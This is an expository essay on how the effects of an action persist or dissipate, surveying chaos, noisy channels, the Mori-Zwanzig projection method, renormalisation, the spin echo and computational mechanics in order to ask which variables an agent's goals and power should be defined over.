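# Predictable and Dissipated Consequences: Which Variables Should an Agent's Goals and Power Be Defined Over?

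## How the effects of an action spread and fade

The word "consequence" can mean the difference an action makes to what happens or the difference it makes to what anyone could expect to happen. An action often makes a large difference of the first kind and very little of the second. Someone who claps once in an empty hall alters the path of nearly every air molecule there, and the molecules never return to the courses they would have followed in silence. But an hour later, a person who learns of the clap has almost no reason to revise any forecast about the air in the hall, whether of its pressure or of where a particular molecule will be.

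Other effects last. If the same person locks the door on leaving, anyone who knows this can predict with some confidence that the door will be locked an hour later. Researchers in four fields have each proposed a version of the idea that good high-level variables are the ones that carry lasting effects: statistical physics, computational mechanics (which groups the past states of a process by what they predict about its future), natural abstraction research and the theory of causal emergence. If they are right, those variables may also be the proper ones for stating an agent's goals and measuring its power.

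### Two senses of consequence

The notation do(a) means that someone intervenes from outside to set a variable to the value a, rather than just observing that value. Seeing open umbrellas is evidence of rain, for example, but handing out umbrellas doesn't cause rain. Let u stand for everything else that affects the outcome, from the exact starting position of every particle to any later noise. We can then hold u fixed and compare the history that follows do(a) with the history that follows an alternative, do(a′). Any difference between the two histories at time t is an effect of the choice.

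The agent does not know u, so it can only assign probabilities to the values u might take. For any later variable Y, this gives one distribution, P(Y_t | do(a)), for the action a and another, P(Y_t | do(a′)), for the alternative a′. A predictable consequence is a difference between these two distributions. A dissipated consequence is a difference between the two histories that leaves the distributions the same, or nearly so. Whether a consequence dissipates therefore depends on what the agent knows, and none would dissipate for an agent that knew u exactly.

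### Measuring what survives

A microstate is a complete specification of a system at one moment, such as the position and velocity of every particle in a gas. A macrostate is a set of microstates grouped by shared properties, such as temperature, volume and particle number. The many-to-one map from microstates to macrostates is called a coarse-graining. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a water bottle. The bottle contains around a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but six numbers are enough to specify its position and orientation.

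Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to guess. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 1 bit for two records of the same fair toss and 0 bits for two separate tosses.

Variables X, Y and Z form a Markov chain when X affects Z only through Y, as when Alice whispers a word to Bob and Bob whispers what he heard to Carol. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives the standard theorem for this case, the data processing inequality I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). In the example, Carol cannot know more about Alice's word than Bob did. The same holds when X is an agent's action and the later variables are successive states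 of the world. If each state depends on the past only through the state just before it, information about the action can only stay the same or decrease over time. Coarse-graining adds one more link to the chain, so a macrostate cannot carry more information about the action than its microstate does.

### An error on the billiard table

Wentworth's usual illustration is an idealised billiard table with no friction and no energy lost in collisions. A player shoots straight down a row of evenly spaced balls but is off by a small angle Δθ. The cue ball drifts sideways by about dΔθ over a gap d, so it strikes the next ball off centre and sends it away at an angle of about (d/2R)Δθ, where R is the radius of a ball. Each collision multiplies the error by the gap divided by the diameter. *Margin of error based on distance and cut angle* (Alciatore, 2003), a worked calculation for pool players, gives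 the same factor for a straight shot. When balls 2.25 inches across are 54 inches apart, the factor is 24, so a player who needs the struck ball to travel within 2 degrees of its intended direction must aim the cue ball to within 0.083 degrees.

If the gap between balls is 0.6 m and their radius is 0.03 m, the error grows by a factor of 10 at each collision. An error of a millionth of a radian becomes a tenth of a radian after five collisions. The small-angle formula gives about one radian, or 57 degrees, after six, but the sixth collision never takes place. A ball that sets off a tenth of a radian off course passes 6.6 cm from the centre of the next ball, and two balls of this size touch only if their centres come within 6 cm. (If 0.6 m is the distance between centres, the factor is 9 and the error after six collisions is a little over half a radian.) In the interview, Wentworth says the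 error roughly doubles each time, which is far too slow for balls this far apart, but his argument needs only that the growth is exponential.

Glancing collisions amplify errors more than head-on ones. At each collision, the error grows by roughly the factor above divided by the cosine of the cut angle, which is the angle between the incoming path and the line joining the two centres. *One Shot, Twenty-One Balls* (Kantor, 2026) proves with computer assistance that, in an idealised model of snooker, a single stroke can pocket all twenty-one object balls from a specially built layout. The cue ball makes twenty collisions in a row at cut angles of 72 to 84 degrees, and a change of aim ends up amplified by about 3 × 10⁴⁰ metres per radian. The player's aim has to fall within a window 9.5 × 10⁻⁴³ radians wide, but the speed of the stroke can be anything from about 9.3 to 12 metres per second and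 the same balls drop into the same pockets. A second layout, in which no object ball is more than three collisions from the cue ball, has a window thirty-nine orders of magnitude wider, so the sensitivity to aim depends on the length of the chain of collisions and hardly at all on the number of balls.

The total energy of the balls on the frictionless table remains predictable because elastic collisions pass energy from ball to ball without creating or destroying any. A player who knew the total to within 1 percent at the start still knows it to within 1 percent after a thousand collisions. A growing error does not always ruin a forecast, either. If a savings balance is known to within 1 percent, the error in pounds grows as the balance compounds, but it stays within 1 percent of the balance. The angle of a ball becomes unpredictable because its error grows while the range of possible angles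 stays the same size.

### Why the information survives and the forecast fails

Frictionless billiards are reversible, meaning that if every velocity were reversed, the balls would retrace their paths. Two different microstates therefore never lead to the same later microstate, and information about the opening shot never disappears. So it is not obvious why forecasts should fail.

A simpler system shows how this is possible. It consists of an endless row of binary digits with a marker between two of them, and an instrument that reads the ten digits on either side of the marker. At each step the marker moves one place to the right. (Mathematicians know this system in another form as the baker's map.) Moving the marker back restores the starting state exactly, so the motion destroys no information. After twenty steps, however, the instrument reads only digits that were not measured at the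 start. The digits that were measured are unchanged, but they are now eleven to thirty places to the left of the marker, where the instrument can't read them. Billiards are more complicated because each visible feature of the later state depends jointly on many unmeasured digits, and not knowing even one of them can spoil the prediction.

Daniel Filan raised a good objection when he interviewed Wentworth. If the world is deterministic, and chaos makes each part of it respond to the finest details of the other parts, then an observer should end up with an excellent record of the starting state. Wentworth replied that an observer's capacity is limited. Ten visible bits may depend on a hundred earlier ones, but they still hold only ten bits, and a person made of some thousands of moles of atoms cannot encode the state of everything else in the universe. The map from the world's state to the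 observer's is therefore many-to-one, even though the laws of motion can be one-to-one. This answer seems sound, and it implies that dissipation depends on the observer as well as the system.

Two different opening shots lead to histories that stay different forever, but the forecast distributions P(Y_t | do(a)) and P(Y_t | do(a′)) spread out over the table until they coincide, except for any difference due to the energy of the shots. *What Do Bouncing Balls Tell Us About the Universe?* (2025) describes this as mixing, through which chaotic systems can eventually end up the same.

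### Noise, chaos and computation

Outside noise can also dissipate an action's effects, even without chaos. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) describes how two distributions come strictly closer together when they pass through a noisy channel, and information is lost. According to Sun, if noise turns a single bit from 0 to 1 with probability a, and from 1 to 0 with probability b, the fraction of the information that gets through is at most 1 − (√(b(1−a)) + √(a(1−b)))². For a bit that flips one time in ten in either direction, at most 64 percent gets through at each step.

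Repeated losses of this kind compound, and information decays exponentially along chains of discrete channels. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2014) shows that it falls much more slowly, as (log log n)/(log n), along n relays that transmit continuous signals with limited average power through Gaussian noise. Redundancy can also reduce the loss. Sun shows that the information reaching any part of a noisy circuit is at most a sum over all the paths that lead there, so extra paths can offset the loss along each one. Von Neumann's method of taking majority votes among copies can keep a computation reliable if the noise is low enough. How fast an effect fades in noise thus depends a good deal on whether anything copies and corrects it.

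In a chaotic system, even a tiny uncertainty can soon make the motion unpredictable. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three disks of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart, and shows that uncertainty about its path grows at least fivefold at every bounce. An uncertainty the width of an atom reaches 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. Greater intelligence can't prevent this, because nobody can launch or measure a ball more precisely than the width of an atom. According to Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*, the physicist Michael Berry calculated that uncertainty about a single electron makes the molecules in a gas unpredictable after 60 collisions, which takes milliseconds. The electron disturbs the molecules through gravity, which nothing can block. AI Impacts points out that the statistics of a chaotic motion are often predictable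 even when the motion itself is not.

How far small-scale errors spread to larger scales in the weather is still an open question. On the prevailing view, the smallest errors grow very quickly and spread upward, which limits forecasts to about two weeks however good the starting data. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that tuning the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, gave useful skill out to 27.5 days, and suggests that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. However, machine-learning models may understate the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compared four other such models with a physics-based model and found that they struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale differences. This weakness could explain smooth behaviour inside a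 model, but it less easily explains skill at forecasting actual weather. If the coupling between scales is weak, a small action may leave the actual large-scale weather, and not just forecasts of it, nearly unchanged for weeks.

The remaining route is computational. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits, which no algorithm running in polynomial time (a standard stand-in for "feasible") can tell apart from pure chance. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a time-bounded entropy, the uncertainty that remains for an observer using the best short program that runs within a given time. For polynomial-time observers they prove that the generator's output has very nearly the maximum entropy of n bits, although its ordinary entropy is only k. (That such generators exist is a conjecture,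 though modern cryptography rests on it.)

Finzi and colleagues also measured how much computation it takes to recover hidden information. They trained a language model to predict the result of four steps of Rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of bits, from a 32-bit starting row with h bits hidden. The computation the model needed to reach the best possible score grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model were trying all 2^h ways of filling in the hidden bits.

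An action's effects can dissipate in the same way. Suppose an agent picks one of a thousand long messages, encrypts it with a short key and throws the key away. The ciphertext may still determine the choice completely, so the mutual information between them remains as high as before, but no feasible calculation can derive one from the other. Mutual information therefore does not reflect this kind of dissipation. To capture it, the definition of a predictable consequence has to use probabilities the agent could actually compute.

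### The two-bit world

The two-bit world is a small example with one lasting effect and one fading effect. An agent sets two bits, K and N, and then leaves them alone. At each step, K keeps its value and N flips with probability 0.1, independently of everything else. If the agent chooses each setting by a fair coin toss, each bit starts with 1 bit of information about the choice made for it.

| Steps after the action | Chance that N has the value the agent set | Bits about the choice in N | Bits about the choice in K |
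| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.531 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.320 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.079 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.008 | 1 |

The 0.531 is 1 minus 0.469, the entropy of the coin that lands one way nine times in ten. N loses the largest fraction at the first step. The fraction that survives each later step rises towards Sun's ceiling of 64 percent without reaching it.

The two senses of consequence also differ clearly for N. For any fixed sequence of flips, do(N = 1) and do(N = 0) lead to opposite values of N at every later step, because the same flips act on opposite starting values. But the agent does not know the flips, and ten steps later the probability that N equals 1 is 0.554 after do(N = 1) and 0.446 after do(N = 0). The gap between these probabilities shrinks by a fifth at every step, and after fifty steps it is about one part in 70,000. Setting K makes the full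 difference at every step, both to the value of K and to its probability.

On the frictionless table, energy behaves like K and a ball's direction behaves like N. Heninger notes that skilled pinball players seem to act on this distinction. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim for ramps that return it, and avoid the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic. Wentworth claims more broadly that people care about impact on macroscopic things, not about the rattling of molecules in the air. An agent in the two-bit world could still want N to equal 1 at step fifty, and its choice would determine whether it did, though the agent could hardly tell which choice to make. Should its goals and power be defined only over variables like K?

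## How statistical physics chooses its variables

Four litres of air hold about 10²³ molecules, and specifying the microstate takes six numbers per molecule. An engineer designing a pump needs only the volume, the temperature and the number of molecules. According to physicists, so few numbers are enough because a handful of quantities persist or change slowly, while nearly everything else about the gas becomes unpredictable in less than a microsecond.

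### Conserved quantities and slow densities

In a sealed, insulated box, the number of molecules and their total energy never change. But a single molecule's velocity changes with every collision, which in ordinary air happens about once every 0.15 nanoseconds. Each collision amplifies any uncertainty about the molecule's direction, as on the billiard table, so after a few dozen collisions its starting velocity is of no practical use for forecasting.

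The local density of a conserved quantity lies between these extremes. If one corner of the box is warmer than the rest, the extra energy can't vanish and has to spread through the neighbouring air. In still air it spreads by diffusion, which works like a random walk. A random walk takes four times as long to cover twice the distance, so a difference over a length L takes roughly L²/D to even out, where D is the diffusivity. For heat in air, D is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. A warm spot one micrometre across disappears in about 50 nanoseconds, while a difference across a metre lasts some 14 hours (draughts shorten this in a real room).

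The same formula shows where this kind of description stops working. Over 70 nanometres, about the distance a molecule travels between collisions, it gives 0.2 nanoseconds. At that scale the energy density changes as fast as anything else in the gas, so we no longer have a reason to prefer it as a variable.

Other variables are slow because of what physicists call a broken symmetry. The atoms of a crystal could have settled into the same pattern a little to the left or right with the same energy, so a displacement that varies gently over a long distance produces only a weak restoring force and relaxes slowly. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (te Vrugt, 2021) lists conserved quantities and broken-symmetry variables as the usual ingredients of a good large-scale description. For a crystal, these are the densities of mass and momentum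 and the gently varying displacements.

### What happens to the variables left out

Suppose that A is the temperature of the air in a room and B the temperature of its brick walls, both measured relative to the outdoors. Each loses heat and gains some from the other:

dA/dt = −aA + bB

dB/dt = cA − γB

Someone who wants to describe the air alone can solve the second equation for B and substitute the answer into the first:

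dA/dt = −aA(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−γs) A(t−s) ds + b e^(−γt) B(0)

The right-hand side has a drift term, which depends on the air's present temperature, and a memory term, which depends on its past temperatures. The past matters because air that was warm earlier heated the walls, and the walls now give some of that heat back. The last term depends on how warm the walls were at the start. Someone who has tracked only the air doesn't know that temperature, so they have to treat the term as noise.

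How far back the memory goes depends on which variable is left out. If the walls take ten hours to adjust, an equation for the air alone needs a record of most of the past day. If we keep the walls and leave out the air, which adjusts in perhaps ten minutes, the equation needs a record of only the last ten minutes. The walls hardly change in that time, so their present temperature can replace the record.

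The Mori-Zwanzig projection method, which Hazime Mori, Robert Zwanzig and others developed around the 1960s, does the same for any system of particles. te Vrugt and Wittkowski (2020), in *Projection operators in statistical mechanics*, derive it in three steps:

1. Choose the variable to keep, A. (The method also works for a set of variables.) The exact laws of motion give its rate of change as iLA, where the operator L, called the Liouvillian, encodes the motion of every particle.
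2. Treat every measurable quantity as a vector, with a scalar product (X, A) that measures how strongly X and A are correlated. The projection PX = (X, A)(A, A)⁻¹A is then the part of X that lies along A. In statistical terms, it is the best linear estimate of X from A. The remainder, QX = X − PX, is uncorrelated with A.
3. Use P and Q to split the exact motion. An operator identity sorts the result into three terms:

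dA/dt = ΩA(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s) A(t−s) ds + F(t)

Here Ω gives the drift, such as the steady turning of magnetic spins in a field. K(s) is the weight on the value of A a time s ago, and F(t) is the influence of everything uncorrelated with A. The equation is so far exact, and as reversible as the laws behind it. If K decays to nearly zero before A has changed much, we can replace A(t−s) with A(t), and the memory term becomes a constant times the present value of A. This is how friction and diffusion enter the equations. The step also requires assuming that the omitted details start in no special arrangement. As te Vrugt and Wittkowski point out, making the same assumption about the final state would let us prove that entropy always falls.

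In the reversible case, *Generalised Langevin Dynamics* (Widder and Schilling, 2026) relates the memory K to the noise F by K(s) = −(F(s), F(0))/(A, A), so the memory lasts exactly as long as the noise stays correlated with itself. A slow variable left out of the chosen set becomes part of F, which then changes slowly and makes the memory long. The memory is short when the set contains every slow variable, because only fast motion remains in F. A long memory is therefore often a sign that a slow variable is missing. It can also come from the projection being linear, which makes A² count as a separate variable from A. Any effect that works through A² then ends up in the memory and the noise, even though A determines A².

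None of this determines which variables a physicist should choose, as te Vrugt and Wittkowski say explicitly. Widder and Schilling go further, deriving Mori's equation without a projection for every system whose motion is reversible and whose statistics are steady, so the form of the equation isn't evidence of anything special about the system. Calculating F requires complete knowledge of the starting microstate. Modellers usually replace F with Gaussian noise, and if A is also Gaussian, the model only reproduces the correlations used to build it.

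Widder and Schilling also consider a perfectly clean division between slow and fast variables. They count a variable x as slow if ‖Lⁿx‖ ≤ ωⁿ‖x‖ for every n, which limits how fast it changes, how fast its rate of change changes, and so on. With this definition, the slow and fast parts never influence each other, so the memory term is exactly zero. They conclude that the term measures coupling between the variables the modeller keeps and those the modeller drops. That makes the Mori-Zwanzig equation a good test of a choice of variables, but the modeller needs some other way to make the choice.

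### Renormalisation

Renormalisation treats spatial scale in much the same way. The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Leo Kadanoff proposed dividing the grid into two-by-two blocks and replacing each block with a single spin that points the way most of the block's spins do. The result is a coarser grid with its own effective temperature, and the procedure can be repeated.

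Each round turns one set of parameters into another. This is easiest to follow in a simpler model, a chain of numbers in which each is tied to its neighbours and a force of strength r pulls each towards zero. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (Zhao, Fogler and You, 2025) solves this model exactly. Averaging over every second number leaves a chain of the same form with a new strength, r′ = 4r + r². If r is exactly 0, it stays at 0, so 0 is a fixed point. If r starts at 0.01, where correlations extend over about ten sites, the next four rounds give 0.040, 0.162, 0.674 and 3.15. The correlation length, counted in sites of the current chain, halves each round.

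A parameter is relevant if its distance from the fixed point grows from round to round, as r's does, and irrelevant if that distance shrinks. Near a fixed point, each doubling of the block size multiplies the distance by 2^y for some exponent y. After twenty doublings, when a block is about a million sites across, a distance with y = 1 has grown about a millionfold and one with y = −1 has shrunk to about a millionth.

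This explains why very different materials can behave alike. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature, the density difference between liquid and vapour shrinks to zero in proportion to the distance from that temperature raised to the power of about 0.33. The magnetisation of certain magnets vanishes with the same exponent. Fluids and magnets differ in many microscopic ways, but near their critical points nearly all of these differences are irrelevant in the technical sense.

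The method works only if the blocks preserve the right feature. As Zhao and colleagues note, majority voting fails for an antiferromagnet, in which neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. Every two-by-two block of the perfect pattern has two spins up and two down, so every vote is tied and the order disappears at the first step. Physicists have traditionally had to guess the right feature in advance.

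### Relevance as information about distant places

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, define the best coarse variable instead of guessing it. They take a small region V, surround it with a buffer to exclude short-range correlations, and call everything beyond the buffer the environment, E. The best coarse variable, H, is the function of V that has the greatest mutual information with E.

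They trained simple neural networks to find H from sample configurations alone. For the Ising model, with one coarse variable per two-by-two block, the trained network gave equal weight to all four spins, which is Kadanoff's rule. Repeating the procedure up to four times on a grid of 128 by 128 spins located the critical temperature to within 1 percent and gave 1.0 ± 0.15 for the exponent that governs the correlation length, whose exact value is 1.

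A harder test used dimers, which are links laid on a grid so that each point touches exactly one. The variables that matter at large scales are patterns that behave like electric fields, rather than the dimers themselves. Theorists had already found these patterns through a change of variables, and training recovered them. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then added pairs of spins that were strongly correlated with each other and with nothing else, and the network gave them no weight. A method that looked for any strong regularity would have kept them. A network trained to reproduce the configurations themselves learned entirely different features.

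Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, proved that this definition agrees with the older one in an important class of cases. They used the information bottleneck, a method that chooses H to minimise

I(V;H) − β I(H;E).

The first term penalises each bit that H retains about the region, and β is the reward for each bit about the environment. When β is low, the best H retains nothing. When β rises just past a threshold, the best H begins to retain information. If the buffer is wide, this information depends on V only through the most relevant quantity in the sense of renormalisation, which is the local quantity whose correlations fade most slowly with distance. For the Ising model at its critical temperature, this quantity is the magnetisation, and the predicted threshold closely matched a numerical calculation on a narrow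 cylinder of spins. The proof covers systems with short-range interactions that a field theory describes, not complex systems in general.

Zhao and colleagues instead asked which variables to discard. Ideally, these are noise variables that are independent of one another. Earlier work had shown that this is equivalent to keeping as much information as possible about the surroundings. Their neural network is invertible, so it separates each configuration into coarse variables and noise without losing information. On a standard two-dimensional field theory, it located a critical point of the kind that theory predicts.

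Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023) use time in place of distance. In *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, they look for the summary of a system's present state that gives the most information about its future state. They prove that if the system's future depends only on its present, the best summary under strong compression consists of the slowly changing variables whenever these are clearly separated from the fast ones. The method can also be applied without that separation, and the team used it to obtain interpretable variables from satellite films of the atmosphere and microscope videos of bacteria.

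The two-bit world shows how this works. Suppose an observer can store information about K and N now in order to predict their values t steps later, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Everything stored about K remains useful, so K is worth storing as soon as β exceeds 1. At most 0.64 of the information stored about N survives one step, by Sun's formula, and at most 0.64ᵗ survives t steps. N is therefore worth storing only if β exceeds 1/0.64ᵗ:

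| Steps ahead | β above which K is worth storing | β above which N is worth storing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 87 |

In Gordon and colleagues' result, the threshold also rises exponentially, in this case with the width of the buffer. But someone still has to choose t and β. For example, an observer who has plenty of memory and cares only about the next step should keep N. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) notes that the bottleneck defines relevance in terms of a variable the user specifies, whereas most renormalisation schemes fix the order of importance in advance.

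### Facts about the gas or about the observer

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes held that the probabilities in statistical physics describe what someone knows. In work he began to publish in 1957, he argued that a person who knows only the average energy of a gas should adopt the distribution with the greatest entropy among those with that average. That distribution is p(x) = e^(−λE(x))/Z, where E(x) is the energy of microstate x, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ is inversely proportional to the temperature. Physicists already used this distribution for a gas at a fixed temperature, but Jaynes derived it without any claim about how the molecules move.

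Jaynes also gave a reason why so little knowledge is usually enough. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, quotes his 1985 argument that if a large-scale phenomenon is reproducible, "all microscopic details that were not reproduced, must be irrelevant" to predicting it. An experimenter who repeats a measurement resets the pressure and temperature but not the exact positions of the molecules. If the result is the same, those positions can't have mattered. Millidge concludes that an abstraction is good or bad only relative to the questions people use it to answer.

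If entropy measures knowledge, then when ice melts in water, our knowledge seems to approach equilibrium rather than the water. The obvious objection is that the ice melts whatever anyone knows about it. Jaynes accepted that entropy depends on which variables the experimenter has chosen, and later illustrated this with two imaginary kinds of argon that no existing instrument can tell apart. When half a mole of each mixes at 300 kelvin, a chemist who knows of only one kind records no change in entropy. Another chemist has discovered a material that lets only one kind through. For this chemist, the entropy has risen by one bit per atom, and the chemist could have used the material to extract up to 1,700 joules of work from the mixing. Both chemists predict their own experiments correctly. The example suggests that entropy depends on what people can do to a system as much as on what they know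 about it.

Katie Robertson, a philosopher of physics, argues for a more objective view. Physicists group microstates to reveal large-scale variables that follow laws of their own, and better microscopes would not change which variables those are. Te Vrugt agrees that this describes much of physics, but gives turbulence as a counterexample. In a turbulent fluid, eddies of every size affect one another, so no scale has laws of its own. Engineers simulate the large eddies and approximate the small ones because their computers can't handle both, so the cutoff between large and small depends on computing power.

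te Vrugt's own position is that the method uses two distributions, one of each kind. One is the actual (quantum) state of the system. The other is a simplified substitute, built by Jaynes's rule from the average values of the chosen variables. Once someone has chosen the variables, whether their averages have stopped changing is a question for experiment. Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore likewise hold that an observer chooses what to measure and the dynamics then determine which macrostates predict it.

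The philosopher Wayne Myrvold offers another way to reduce the observer's role. Te Vrugt illustrates it with Alice, who believes that a gas started in the left half of a box, and Bob, who believes that it started in the right half. If each uses their belief to calculate a detailed probability distribution for the gas at a much later time, the two distributions differ enormously but give the same probabilities for every feasible measurement. The choice of which half to fill is therefore a dissipated consequence, and nearly every observer will agree that it is. This agreement depends on which measurements count as feasible, though, and a famous experiment shows that this can be hard to judge.

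### The spin echo

In 1950 Erwin Hahn reported a signal that faded to nothing and then came back. The nuclei of hydrogen atoms behave like small magnets, and a pulse of radio waves can tip them perpendicular to a steady magnetic field. They then rotate around the field in step, which produces a signal in a nearby coil. The field is never quite uniform, so some nuclei rotate slightly faster than others. As they drift out of step, their contributions cancel and the signal fades.

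Let ω be how much faster or slower than average a given nucleus turns. After a time τ it is ahead or behind by an angle ωτ. If the values of ω follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 radians per second, the signal after τ has fallen to e^(−(1000τ)²/2) of its original strength. At 5 milliseconds that is about four parts in a million. A second pulse then turns every nucleus half a turn about an axis lying across the field, which changes each angle from ωτ to −ωτ. The nuclei go on turning at their old rates. Another 5 milliseconds add ωτ to each angle, every total comes to zero, and the signal reappears. (Hahn used two quarter-turn pulses, which bring back only part of the signal. Herman Carr and Edward Purcell introduced the half-turn in 1954.)

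te Vrugt and Wittkowski use the Mori-Zwanzig method to derive the standard equations for spins in a field, in which the total spin decays without any memory. An equation of this kind, fitted to the first 5 milliseconds, would predict that the second pulse does nothing. The fading had a different cause here. Each nucleus kept its own rate of turning throughout, so the description had left out a huge number of variables that did not change at all, and the supposed noise still held a complete record of the starting direction.

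Reversing the balls on a frictionless table would also bring back their starting positions, but someone would have to reverse each ball separately and with extreme precision. The radio pulse acts on all the nuclei alike, so the experimenter needs no information about individual nuclei. The echo weakens the longer the experimenter waits, because nuclei also disturb one another and molecules move into parts of the field with a different strength. In 1971 Won-Kyu Rhim, Alexander Pines and John Waugh used a more elaborate series of pulses to reverse even the mutual disturbances in a solid, partly recovering a signal that had looked permanently lost.

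The definition of a predictable consequence must therefore specify what happens after the action. Let a be the direction in which the nuclei point after the first pulse, and let Y be the signal at 10 milliseconds. Without a second pulse, P(Y | do(a)) is nearly the same for every direction, so the choice of a has dissipated. With a second pulse at 5 milliseconds, the echo shows which direction the experimenter chose. Whether information about an action has dissipated depends on which operations are available later, so an agent with a radio transmitter has more lasting variables available than an agent with only a receiving coil.

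## Macrostates defined by what they predict

The Mori-Zwanzig equation can show that variables were badly chosen, but someone still has to propose them. Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989, constructs variables from a record of measurements. It starts from the principle that two pasts should be distinguished only if they lead to different predictions about the future.

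### Causal states

Suppose a lift runs up and down between floors 1 and 4, stopping at each, and someone writes down the floor at every stop. The record reads 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2 and so on. The current floor does not always predict the next one, because a lift at floor 3 may be going up or down, but the last two stops always do. All records that end in 2, 3 have the same future, which begins with 4, and all records that end in 4, 3 share a different future, which begins with 2.

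Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities to every possible future:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2)

The lift has six causal states: floor 1, floor 4, and floors 2 and 3 in each direction. A process's causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form its ε-machine. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes the ε-machine as the optimal predictor that stores the least information.

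No grouping of histories coarser than the causal states predicts as well. Shalizi and Moore cite a proof of this in *What Is a Macrostate?*. Two histories with the same forecast can be merged without making prediction worse, but merging two with different forecasts replaces both forecasts with an average that is wrong for each history. In the two-bit world, for example, someone who knows the present value of N gives either a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance that N will be 1 at the next step. Ignoring the present value replaces both forecasts with 50 percent and loses 0.531 bits of information about the next value. So a grouping that predicts as well as the full history can split a causal state unnecessarily, but it can't merge two causal states.

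The statistical complexity, C, is the entropy of the causal state, which is the number of bits an observer has to store to predict as well as possible. The predictive information, E, is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future, and it can never exceed C. The lift moves deterministically through six equally common states, so C and E are both log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The floor number alone provides 1.92 bits. The remaining two-thirds of a bit is the direction of travel, which affects the prediction at two stops out of three. For N, an observer has to store 1 bit to gain 0.531 bits about the future.

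### What the observer supplies

Shalizi and Moore use this construction to argue that macrostates are both subjective and objective. An observer starts with quantities they can measure and want to predict. If the present readings predict worse than the full record of readings, the observer needs another variable. For instance, a magnet's response to a field depends on the fields applied to it before, so a physicist must either keep that history or also measure the magnetisation. An observer may also have to drop a distinction. In some liquid crystals the rod-shaped molecules are the same at both ends, so an instrument that reported which way they pointed would give one of two opposite answers at random.

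This process of adding and dropping ends at the causal states. They are Markovian, meaning that knowing the earlier states in addition to the present one does not improve the prediction of the next. The causal states are the unique coarsest set of states that predicts the starting measurements optimally. Once those measurements are fixed, the system's dynamics determine this set, and the observer has no further choice.

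Two people watching the lift could each make a yes-or-no measurement. One records whether the floor number is odd. The answers alternate, so this person needs two causal states and never needs to know the direction of travel. The other records whether the lift is at floor 1. To predict its return, this person has to count the stops since the last visit, and the count distinguishes the same six states that a complete list of floors would. The two observers choose what to record but not how many states they then need, so macrostates depend on the observer through the choice of measurement.

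The interval between measurements is part of that step. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of gas whose pressure and internal energy someone reads once a year. Each reading is useless for predicting the next, so both variables drop out, though more frequent readings would have kept them in.

Shalizi and Moore write that "Nature has no preferred questions". Computational mechanics can turn almost any measurement into well-behaved macrostates, but it gives no basis for choosing what to measure. This is a serious limitation for an agent that wants to know what to care about. Shalizi and Moore also admit that they can't explain why some variables, such as temperature, work well for almost every system.

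Shalizi and Moore compare levels of description by their predictive efficiency, E/C, which is the fraction of the stored information that bears on the future. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, the internal energy fluctuates slightly. It takes 33.3 bits to specify, and 28.9 of these help to predict the energy a millisecond later, an efficiency of 0.87. The microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, about half of which help to predict the microstate a nanosecond later. Shalizi and Moore say that one variable emerges from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and predicts more efficiently. Their comparison favours the microstate by giving it a much shorter interval to predict over, since its efficiency over a millisecond would be almost zero. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that replacing a redundant set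 of histories with causal states can also raise the ratio, because it reduces the memory required and leaves the predictions unchanged.

### Three kinds of closure

A macroscopic variable has closure if microscopic details do not improve predictions of its future. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares this with running a program. When a computer executes c = a + b, c depends on the values of a and b, not on the states of individual electrons in the transistors.

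To make the idea exact, they take a microscopic process X and a macroscopic variable Z that is a function of it, and build two machines. The ε-machine of Z groups the past of Z by what it predicts about the future of Z. Their new υ-machine (after the Greek letter upsilon) groups the past of X by what it predicts about the future of Z. The two machines have the same target, but the second can use microscopic evidence. Rosas and colleagues then define three kinds of closure:

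- Informational closure: the past of Z gives as much information about the future of Z as the past of X does.
- Causal closure: the states of the two machines correspond one to one.
- Computational closure: the causal states of Z are a coarse-graining of the causal states of X.

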